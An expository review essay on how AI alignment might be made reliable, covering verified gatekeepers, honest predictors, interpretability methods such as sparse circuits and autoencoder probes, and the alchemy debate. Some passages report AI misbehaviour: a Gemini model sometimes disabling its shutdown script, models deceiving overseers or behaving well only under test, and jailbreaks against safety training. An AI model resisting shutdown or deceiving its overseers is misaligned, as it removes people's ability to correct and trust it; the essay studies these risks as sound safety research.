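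They add that most other safety methods also need a formal statement of what the AI should optimise. This is true of RLHF, which uses a learned score for human approval as a proxy for what people want. But this shows only that the other methods have the same problem.

### An honest predictor with no stake in the outcome

Developers might describe harm in ordinary language, rather than define it formally, and ask an AI how likely harm is. Dalrymple and colleagues put this near the bottom of their scale for specifications if nobody can see how the AI interprets the description. The approach would be more useful if developers had a good reason to trust the AI's answers, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to provide in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

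A language model that learns to imitate human text may also learn to imitate human motives, such as self-preservation. RLHF can make this worse, because it rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them. Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor on data that presents statements as claims someone made, which may or may not be true. If a drug company's website states that a pill is safe, the data would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The predictor would treat the pill's actual safety as a separate unknown and learn to estimate the probability that the pill is safe from all the evidence, aiming for the answer that Bayesian probability theory would give.

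The training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. The predictor may forecast that an answer would cause a riot, but causing or preventing the riot doesn't affect its reward in training. Separate code that people can audit controls the release of answers. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a harm that the designers have specified, and it withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set threshold.

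Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with this safeguard, would raise the odds of the harm by more than an agreed amount. Their theorem limits the chance that training produces one:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

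Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to harm them gradually. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice the errors could be closely linked, since a predictor that wrongly treats one kind of flattery as harmless could make all 10,000 for that same reason.

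Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly favours dangerous predictors. This is plausible, but the theorem assumes that C has a limit and does not show that the limit is low. If C were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 100% and would guarantee nothing. Given the assumption about C, the proof takes only a few lines of algebra. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number. Experiments could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

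They also list what their argument does not establish. It does not cover:

- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power
- people who deliberately misuse the predictor, or inputs designed to trick it
- dangers that even an ideal reasoner would miss, given the same data
- starting assumptions or data that somebody has manipulated
- AI agents that developers build around the predictor, or several predictors that interact

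The proposal is also incomplete as an engineering plan. Bengio and colleagues say what rewriting the training data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for doing it. They assume that the safeguard would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were ideal, although many small risks could add up. Designers must still choose which harm to guard against. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve alignment by itself, but they think an imperfect one is enough here because the predictor's training does not optimise for it.

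Developers therefore cannot yet use the theorem to certify any particular system. The theorem is useful mainly because it reduces a broad claim about honesty to two quantities that critics can dispute.

### Can a gatekeeper check every program?

Verification has a mathematical limit, even with a perfect specification and world model. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this result to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which ones may run. The gatekeeper may approve a program only on evidence that a machine can check in a finite time.

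Suppose the rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. An assistant submits a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem since 1742, is true. Proving that the program obeys the rule would therefore prove the conjecture.

The same trick works with any computation. An assistant can write a program that runs the computation and opens the safe if the computation stops. A gatekeeper that could approve every safe program would then recognise every computation that never stops, which contradicts Turing's theorem. The gatekeeper can still confirm every violation by running the program until the safe opens. But the gatekeeper cannot always confirm either compliance with or violation of a rule that every customer must eventually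 get an answer, because a customer who is still waiting may get an answer later.

Pérez-Acle also showed how to construct a safe program that a given gatekeeper will never approve. The program searches for evidence that would make the gatekeeper approve it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Approval would therefore lead the program to open the safe, so a gatekeeper that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one. The search never succeeds and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

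A time limit makes the question answerable, since the gatekeeper can run each program for the whole period. But no method that is always right can be much faster. A program can run the gatekeeper's method on itself and then do the opposite of what the method predicts, so if the method finishes early, its verdict on that program is wrong.

Despite these results, a careful gatekeeper never has to admit an unsafe program, though it does have to turn away or delay some safe ones. Difficult cases also seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Watching the first eight steps of the longest programs missed 30% of the unsafe ones, but watching 128 steps missed none. These figures provide little evidence about an AI trying to mislead its gatekeeper, because it would not write random programs.

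The most practical reply is that a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program. It needs a set of programs whose membership it can check, and which includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse. One established method is proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof of its own safety and the gatekeeper rejects any program without one. The program's author, who knows how it works, has to find the proof. The gatekeeper only has to check it, so it need not trust the AI that wrote the program and its proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code.

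This reply defeats the general objection from undecidability. In the grid example, engineers don't need to verify every possible controller. They can train many and use one that passes, though they may have to reject a better controller because they can't prove it safe. Pérez-Acle found that the share of safe systems rejected varies greatly. A crude test that accepted only systems with no forbidden operation passed 72% of the safe systems with three states, but only 47% of those with five. More careful methods settled 98% of all programs of up to four instructions.

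We do not know how much usefulness an advanced AI would lose in this way. A neural network computing a single output performs a fixed number of steps, so Turing's theorem does not rule out verifying it. The obstacles are the amount of computation required and the need to specify what a good output is.

### From proving to specifying

Until recently, proofs about software required so much expert labour that few organisations could afford them. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched a programme to have AI do much of this work. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a gatekeeper with three components: one to help experts build world models and specifications, one to search for proofs, and one to train AI systems that are easy to verify. He wanted to demonstrate the method in a field where it could be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing electricity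 grids.

Dalrymple also hoped to persuade researchers that gatekeepers could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years, and meanwhile provide more than 5% of the economic value that the AI would produce without restrictions. He argued that countries might then find it in their interest to agree to use such AI only behind gatekeepers.

In 2025 ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million grant to cover the machine-learning research, then dropped the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, so ARIA would instead build better tools for those models to use. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall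 to protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She confirmed that the £18 million would go to verification tools. She also judged that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. This is a considerable change of purpose, because the programme no longer counts on an agreement that would require a guarantee before anyone deploys a powerful AI system. A verified firewall, for example, protects a power station from attack, including attack by AI, but the proof doesn't cover the AI that wrote the firewall.

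AI progress has supported Dalrymple's expectation about proofs. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous open problems in mathematics. The same ability could help with systems such as the grid controller. Ammann thinks a conventional proof may be out of reach for a neural network that runs a real grid, but an AI could search for a certificate instead. The certificate might be a function that gives every state of the grid a height, like a point on the side of a bowl. If every step leads downhill, the grid must settle towards the bottom. Finding such a function is hard, but a small trusted program can check it with much less computation.

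AI's success in mathematics does not carry over to the other two parts of a guarantee. Mathematicians had stated the problems precisely before any AI tried to solve them. Nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for a chatbot not to harm its users, or a complete model of the world it operates in. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust in a guarantee to depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully.

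As Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview, a proof is harder to cheat than a test because it has to cover all cases, not only those a tester chose. But an AI can satisfy a poor specification in an unintended way. For example, if the specification says only that a firewall must never let an intruder in, a firewall that blocks all traffic provably satisfies it. Engineers can add that the firewall must let authorised traffic through, but then they have to define "authorised". Ammann's programme is funding tools that would help people find gaps in a specification by showing them unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

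Those tools will themselves use AI. A proof checker can reject a false proof even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable, but it cannot tell whether a specification that the AI proposed leaves out something people care about. Ammann lists this dependence on AI among the programme's open questions. How much AI can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it already is, and she is unsure whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

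The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Massachusetts, focuses on definitions as well as proofs. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They want to follow the model of modern cryptography by defining safety properties in advance and inventing mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. RESI also plans to work out which guarantees are impossible under given assumptions. It has not yet settled the topics of its working groups, so it has no results to assess.

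One of its aims is to find out whether guarantees still hold when developers combine verified parts into larger systems of models, tools, people and institutions. Bengio and colleagues left that question open even for several copies of their own predictor.

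## Relying on an understanding of how the model works

A guarantee about a network can hold even if nobody knows how the network produces its outputs. Interpretability researchers study how networks do this, and some expect that knowledge to make alignment methods more reliable. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues that the better developers understand why an alignment method works, the more likely it is to keep working, or at least the more likely they are to get a warning before it fails.

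Gao compares working on a model without understanding how it works to fixing a program by switching vaguely relevant settings until it runs. Suppose a shop's sales report crashes every night at midnight, and an engineer finds that it runs if she starts it at 1 a.m. instead. She doesn't know how long this fix will last. If she then discovers that the report reads a file that another program is still writing at midnight, she knows the crashes will return if that program is ever still writing at 1 a.m.

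So far, there is better evidence that understanding helps people foresee failures than that it makes methods cope better with distribution shift.

### Circuits small enough to read

A network consists of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. In an ordinary, "dense" network, almost every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, and a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights (connection strengths) to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

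They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close text that opened with a double one. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in equally capable dense models.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. When the quoted text is about to end, a later component finds the position that the first neuron marked and copies the second neuron's value from there.

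Another circuit decides whether to write one closing bracket at the end of a list, or two if the list is inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and writes two brackets if the average is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets among ten symbols has an average of 0.2, so the model answers correctly. If the same list grows to forty symbols, the average falls to 0.05, and we would expect the model to wrongly write only one bracket.

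Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit, then confirmed it by testing the complete model on long lists. They also caused the opposite error by putting an unmatched open bracket in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. A tester who had tried only short lists would have had no reason to expect the failure on long ones, so the experiment is good evidence that people can use an understanding of how a model works to predict a failure.

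This evidence comes from very small models, however. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each took about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They hope instead to use a sparse model as a readable stand-in for a dense one, by training it alongside "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. In an early trial, they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other type.

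### When a readable circuit is the wrong one

Gao proposes two ways to measure progress. Researchers can test whether they have understood a feature by writing down when it should be active, replacing the real activations with ones predicted from that description, and seeing whether the model still performs well. They can test a circuit by checking whether it is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is meant to explain. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests anyone has devised, so researchers have to use looser ones.

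A false explanation can pass a looser test. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the sparse-model experiments on simple English sentences and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then invented a meaningless task in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. There was no reason for the model to have learned this task, so the search had apparently assembled a new circuit by choosing which parts of the model to delete.

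Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". The sentences he used for the search always paired a male name with a female one, so a model could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the complete model was still right 81% of the time, so it must mostly have been matching the first name. But the search often returned a circuit that used only the other rule and was almost always wrong on those sentences. Anyone who trusted that circuit would have made confident but false predictions about the model.

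Drori notes that he deleted parts of the model by setting them to zero, and that freezing them at their average values might have given more faithful circuits. His results are also evidence against the search method, not against sparse training itself. The bracket result still holds because the researchers checked their prediction on the complete model. But this means developers need new tests to confirm each explanation, and they want explanations partly for situations they can't test.

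Later work on sparse models is encouraging. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. Dense models look harder to interpret. In 2026, Anthropic researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability journal, about rewriting a model in terms of more readable "virtual weights". Even after keeping only the most helpful ones, they had more virtual weights than the original model had weights.

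### Estimating behaviour without trusting samples

If a full explanation is as large as the network, no person can understand it, but a program might be able to process it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, aims to make this possible. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a way to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic by analysing its weights, when running the model on test inputs would take too long.

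Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion billion trials without a catastrophe to establish a rate that low. But someone who knows from the model's structure that the three events are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million trials in all. The structural knowledge is essential because if the three events always happened together, the probability of a catastrophe would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate.

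The centre's researchers believe that such knowledge is available for every network. Their matching sampling principle starts from the usual way of estimating a network's average output, which is to run it on N random inputs and take the mean. The squared error of that estimate is typically V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every network has an explanation, at most about as long as its list of weights, that would allow an algorithm to achieve

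average squared error ≤ V/N

in no more computing time than the N runs would take. An explanation could cheat by simply stating the answer. To prevent this, the algorithm has to answer randomly chosen questions from a large family, and the explanation is too short to list all the answers.

The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a word the centre has not formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes it as a rule never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic algorithm counts those hundred outputs as 1 but continues to predict an average of 0 for the rest, until it has a reason based on the network's structure to change that estimate.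 This is a sensible precaution against a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

*Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by the centre's Jacob Hilton, calls the principle a conjecture. The argument for it is that large regularities have causes. If analysis predicts an average of 0.5 but the true average is 0.49, and there are far too many possible inputs for the difference to be luck, something in the network's structure must cause it, and an explanation can point to that structure. This makes it plausible that an explanation exists, but developers would also have to find it. The centre's researchers expect that a second algorithm could build up the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

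The principle has so far worked best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights and random inputs. Its method tracks the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network.

This can beat sampling. For example, suppose a neuron receives a signal from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A short calculation gives its exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging a hundred samples would typically give an answer that is off by about 0.06. In later layers, the signals are no longer exactly normal and they depend on one another, so the method also tracks the variances, the correlations between pairs of neurons and, if more accuracy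 is needed, similar statistics for larger groups.

Wu and colleagues proved that for a network with n neurons in each layer, their method reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The method is therefore about n times faster on wide enough networks. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a fairly small error and neurons that compute polynomials. In experiments with more common neurons, on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

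The results in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) that matter most for safety concern rare events. A million samples will probably miss an event with a probability of one in a hundred million. According to the paper, its method can sometimes estimate such a probability to within 30% with a similar amount of computation. Ordinary training has the same weakness as sampling, since it can't correct a failure that never occurs in its examples. If developers instead trained a model to lower a mechanistic estimate of a catastrophe's probability, they could penalise the catastrophe before it happened.

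This is still a long way off. The method leaves out certain unusual patterns because they are negligible in a random network, which has learned nothing, but training creates exactly this kind of pattern. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 weights. The centre's researchers would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the collection's larger models, including that one. Leading AI models have many billions of weights. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper, and in practice it often takes longer than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

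According to Winer, the estimates would also have to work for realistic inputs, such as the messages people send to ChatGPT, and researchers would need a precise function that scores how good an output is. That function is a specification, and writing one is also the main unsolved problem of the guaranteed-safety approach.

The centre is making progress on related problems. It has extended its methods to several other random mathematical objects and is running a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks. By the end of 2025, its researchers had also reported substantial progress on two-layer networks with a trained second layer. The work on random networks shows that an algorithm can sometimes learn more about a network from its weights than from the same amount of testing.

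### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why the company's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team was disappointed by its own and others' progress. One obstacle is that when researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which hides what the disabled part did. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be readable would become efficient enough to use for leading AI systems.

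The team now starts from a practical goal, such as detecting deception in future models, and chooses a task on a current model that can measure progress towards it. Researchers try the simplest method first and develop new ones only if simple ones fail. In one investigation, a Gemini model solving maths problems learned that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Without looking inside the network, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

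Google DeepMind's team used to think that methods based on a network's internals were inherently more rigorous, but it no longer does. The team also mentions a case in which Anthropic's researchers repaired a safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting the model's activations, though they understood very little about the mechanism involved.

Much of the Google DeepMind team's work is heuristic, since the team keeps whatever succeeds on the task. The team acknowledges Goodhart's law applies to such tasks. For example, a lie detector could score perfectly while catching only models that write "I should lie now". Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point and that their users are hoping they last long enough. But the two sides disagree mainly about how to divide researchers' time. The team calls full reverse engineering one bet among several, and Gao agrees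 that it may prove impossible.

### A failed prediction about interpretable classifiers

One experiment that strongly influenced the team's change of direction tested something close to Gao's claim. It involved sparse autoencoders, for several years the most popular tool for finding concepts inside language models.

At each step, a language model represents its text as a list of several thousand activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum,

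x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

where x is the original list, each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each z says how strongly that pattern is present. There may be 131,000 patterns, but training pushes almost all the z values to zero, so that only a hundred or so are active at any time. Researchers hope that each one, called a latent, will stand for a single concept, such as "mentions of living rooms".

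If it does, the latents should be useful for building a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations to detect something about the text. An ordinary linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the activations, so it can easily pick up accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful requests in the data all end with a bracket, the probe may learn to detect brackets. Google DeepMind's team expected that a probe built from a few meaningful latents would be more likely to ignore such patterns and so work better on new kinds of input.

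In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, trained probes to detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2. Some requests in the training data contained jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The team tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

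The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar inputs and 0.999 on the new ones. Probes that used about 20 latents also did nearly perfectly on familiar inputs but were distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar inputs but by 0.048 on the new ones, so a developer who tested only on familiar inputs would hardly have noticed the loss. They also suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not have helped.

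*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a much broader comparison, on 113 datasets. Probes built from latents beat the best ordinary method on 2.2% of them. They did no better than ordinary methods on average when training examples were scarce or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong. Ordinary probes also usually did better when the researchers changed the inputs of eight datasets after training, for example by translating them.

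One of those eight tasks was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A single latent scored 0.99 on it in English and 0.64 after translation into French. When the researchers tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent responded more weakly in all of them and not at all in French. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was correct for every English example, but nobody could have used it to predict the failure in French. The bracket circuit allowed a prediction because it showed how the model calculates its answer, while a label describes only what a part of the model seems to respond to.

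Some of the earlier evidence for autoencoders came from weak comparisons. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared latents taken from every word of a prompt with ordinary probes that used only the last word, the latents did better on 19.6% of datasets. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could use every word as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results misled the researchers several times in this way, although they had wanted autoencoders to succeed.

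Results from 2026 suggest that many latents don't correspond to real features of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers had often judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations, and this experiment shows that an autoencoder can do fairly well by that measure while missing almost all the true features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's own neurons can describe its behaviour as sparsely as an autoencoder's latents.

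Google DeepMind's team still recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. For example, before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests detected question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so they corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe.

These experiments don't refute Gao, because he argues for a complete understanding and autoencoders provide a partial and often inaccurate one. His own work takes a different approach. But the failed prediction was a natural one to make from his argument, and the people who made it wanted the method to work. For now, most of the evidence suggests that interpretable methods don't cope better with distribution shift.

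### Axioms as a mark of quality

Other researchers have tried to ensure that explanations are good by deriving them from axioms. This is common in attribution, which divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. For example, a bank might want to tell an applicant how much her income and her savings each contributed to her credit score.

The best-known method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share a team's earnings among its members. Suppose a credit model gives 20 points to a reference applicant with a low income and no savings. Raising the income alone brings the score to 50, adding savings alone brings it to 30, and doing both brings it to 80. Raising the income adds 30 points if done first and 50 if done second, so the income's Shapley value is the average, 40. The savings add 10 points if they come first and 30 if they come second, so their Shapley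 value is 20.

These numbers satisfy two axioms:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score. Here 40 + 20 = 80 − 20.
- **Linearity:** if a bank adds the scores of two models together, each input's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for the two models.

With two further conditions, that interchangeable inputs get equal credit and irrelevant ones get none, the Shapley value is the only possible answer. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised it in machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The same year Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which also satisfies completeness and linearity and suits neural networks. It moves in a straight line from the reference input r to the actual input x and measures the slope of the output along the way:

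attribution of input i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average slope with respect to input i

Both methods are principled in that they follow from stated axioms, and the axioms sound like what anyone would want from an explanation. But Blair Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that the same axioms can make an explanation useless for some questions people ask.

Suppose two credit models consider only income. Both give 20 points at the reference income of £20,000 and 60 points at the applicant's income of £40,000. Completeness then fixes the attribution to income at +40 for both. But at £42,000, one model's score rises to 65 and the other's drops to 50, so the applicant can't tell from the +40 whether a pay rise would help her.

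The same problem arises with many inputs. If a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, linearity lets us treat each contribution as its own small model, and completeness determines its attribution from its values at the applicant and the reference. We therefore can't learn from the attributions how the score changes near the applicant. Neural networks are flexible enough that two of them can share these values but behave in opposite ways near the applicant.

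Bilodeau and colleagues proved that in such cases no rule for predicting "up" or "down" from the attributions is reliably better than guessing. In the worst case, the share of real rises that a rule identifies and the share of real falls that it identifies add up to no more than 100%. Someone who ignores the attributions and says "up" at random 70% of the time does equally well, identifying 70% of the rises and 30% of the falls.

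The theorem doesn't show that attributions are always uninformative, since a model whose score rises steadily with income would not have this problem. Shapley values are still mathematically sound and remain a reasonable way to divide a total. But the applicant is asking a different question, which the bank can answer by running the model again with an income of £42,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach in general. Once people specify exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can do better than many sophisticated attribution methods.

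Julius Adebayo and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that convincing explanations need testing. They examined methods that highlight the parts of an image that a classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced almost the same pictures, and a simple edge detector that used no classifier produced similar ones. The pictures had looked convincing because they traced the object's outline, where people expected a good classifier to look.

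## Improving alignment by trial and correction

Adebayo and colleagues learned which explanations to distrust by testing them. Many researchers expect reliability in alignment to come mainly from similar work, and think developers should build systems, find out how they fail and fix them. Most technologies became reliable this way, often before anyone had a theory of how they worked.

### The alchemy debate

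In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said at the NIPS conference that machine learning had become alchemy (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made useful discoveries by trial and error but couldn't explain them. One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training. It works extremely well, but he complained that nobody understood why.

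Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, objected in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He agreed that understanding is good, but thought that Rahimi's attitude had done damage before. According to LeCun, researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a good solution. They favoured methods with proofs, although neural networks worked well in practice. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere.

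LeCun was largely right about what happened. From the mid-1990s until the late 2000s, most machine-learning researchers turned away from neural networks. Many preferred support vector machines, whose training problem is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, so the training procedure is certain to find the best setting. A network's training problem is more like a mountain range, and researchers feared that gradient descent would get stuck in a high valley. This turned out to be rare in large networks. Meanwhile, by the late 1990s, a system based on LeCun's own networks was reading more than 10% of the cheques in the United States.

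But the missing proof was only one reason researchers neglected neural networks. Support vector machines were easier to use and often about as accurate on the small data sets of the time. The network that changed most researchers' minds in 2012 learned from 1.2 million labelled images on two graphics processors, and neither that data set nor such cheap computing power existed in the 1990s. Even if the field had ignored proofs, it might have waited years for the same results. Still, the lack of a proof was a poor reason to neglect a method that already worked.

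In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that alchemical work speeds the field up and that "math for math's sake" would not help, so he wasn't asking anyone to neglect such methods. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, partly so that newcomers could learn what experienced researchers knew by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), he and Recht added that better experiments, meaning controlled ones like those physicists run, mattered more to them than more theory. They called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

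Their best argument is that a developer who knows only that the whole recipe works can't tell which parts are safe to replace. For example, researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent trains it well. If somebody then substitutes a faster training procedure, the network may do worse on new data, because its design was tuned to the old procedure. The addendum also corrected one of the talk's examples of unstable training. A colleague had traced it to an ordinary software bug, a rounding change that turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

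Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, commented on the dispute in *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (February 2018). He agreed with LeCun that people with a practical goal should not reject an algorithm just because it lacks a theory. But he thought people who want to understand a field can sensibly start with the problems that theory handles best and then extend the theory. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their language suggests, since both accepted that methods are often invented before anyone can explain them, and both wanted the explanation eventually.

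### The case for working on real systems

In 2016, Christiano made an early case for alignment research on the systems that people will actually build. He saw more than a 10% chance that developers would reach human-level AI by extending existing methods, without any new idea about how intelligence works. Researchers could start work on such systems immediately, because most proposals for aligning them did not depend on details that were still unknown.

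Even if the proposals did depend on those details, guessing would waste a limited amount of effort. Suppose four designs for advanced AI are equally likely and each needs its own alignment method. An hour spent now on one of them has a one in four chance of being useful, so researchers who wait to learn the design can be at most four times as efficient. They also lose all the years they spend waiting. If such systems turn out to be impossible to align, people need to know early, because they would then have to agree not to build them.

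The leading models of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so researchers who took this advice have been able to experiment on the kind of system that worried them. But Christiano admitted in 2016 that nobody could yet turn the available proposals into code. Researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run.

The standard objection is that developers will get only one attempt at aligning the first AI powerful enough to take control. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano accepts this but argues that they can still learn beforehand, for example by studying whether models change their behaviour to deceive their overseers. He also expects developers to keep training models as their abilities gradually increase, rather than jump from a weak system to a very strong one. He is more worried about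 institutions. A company can sell a valuable product without solving alignment, so commercial failure may not force anyone to solve it in time.

The laboratories have adopted a similar strategy. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that methods for finding and fixing safety problems are hard to plan in advance and have to be developed iteratively. The company did not claim to know how hard alignment was, but thought that if the evidence turned out to be very bad, the right response might be to halt AI progress while safety research continued.

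Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers frequent feedback because it once misled itself by working without any. In 2024 the team spent much of its effort making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It now recommends exercises with a known answer. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

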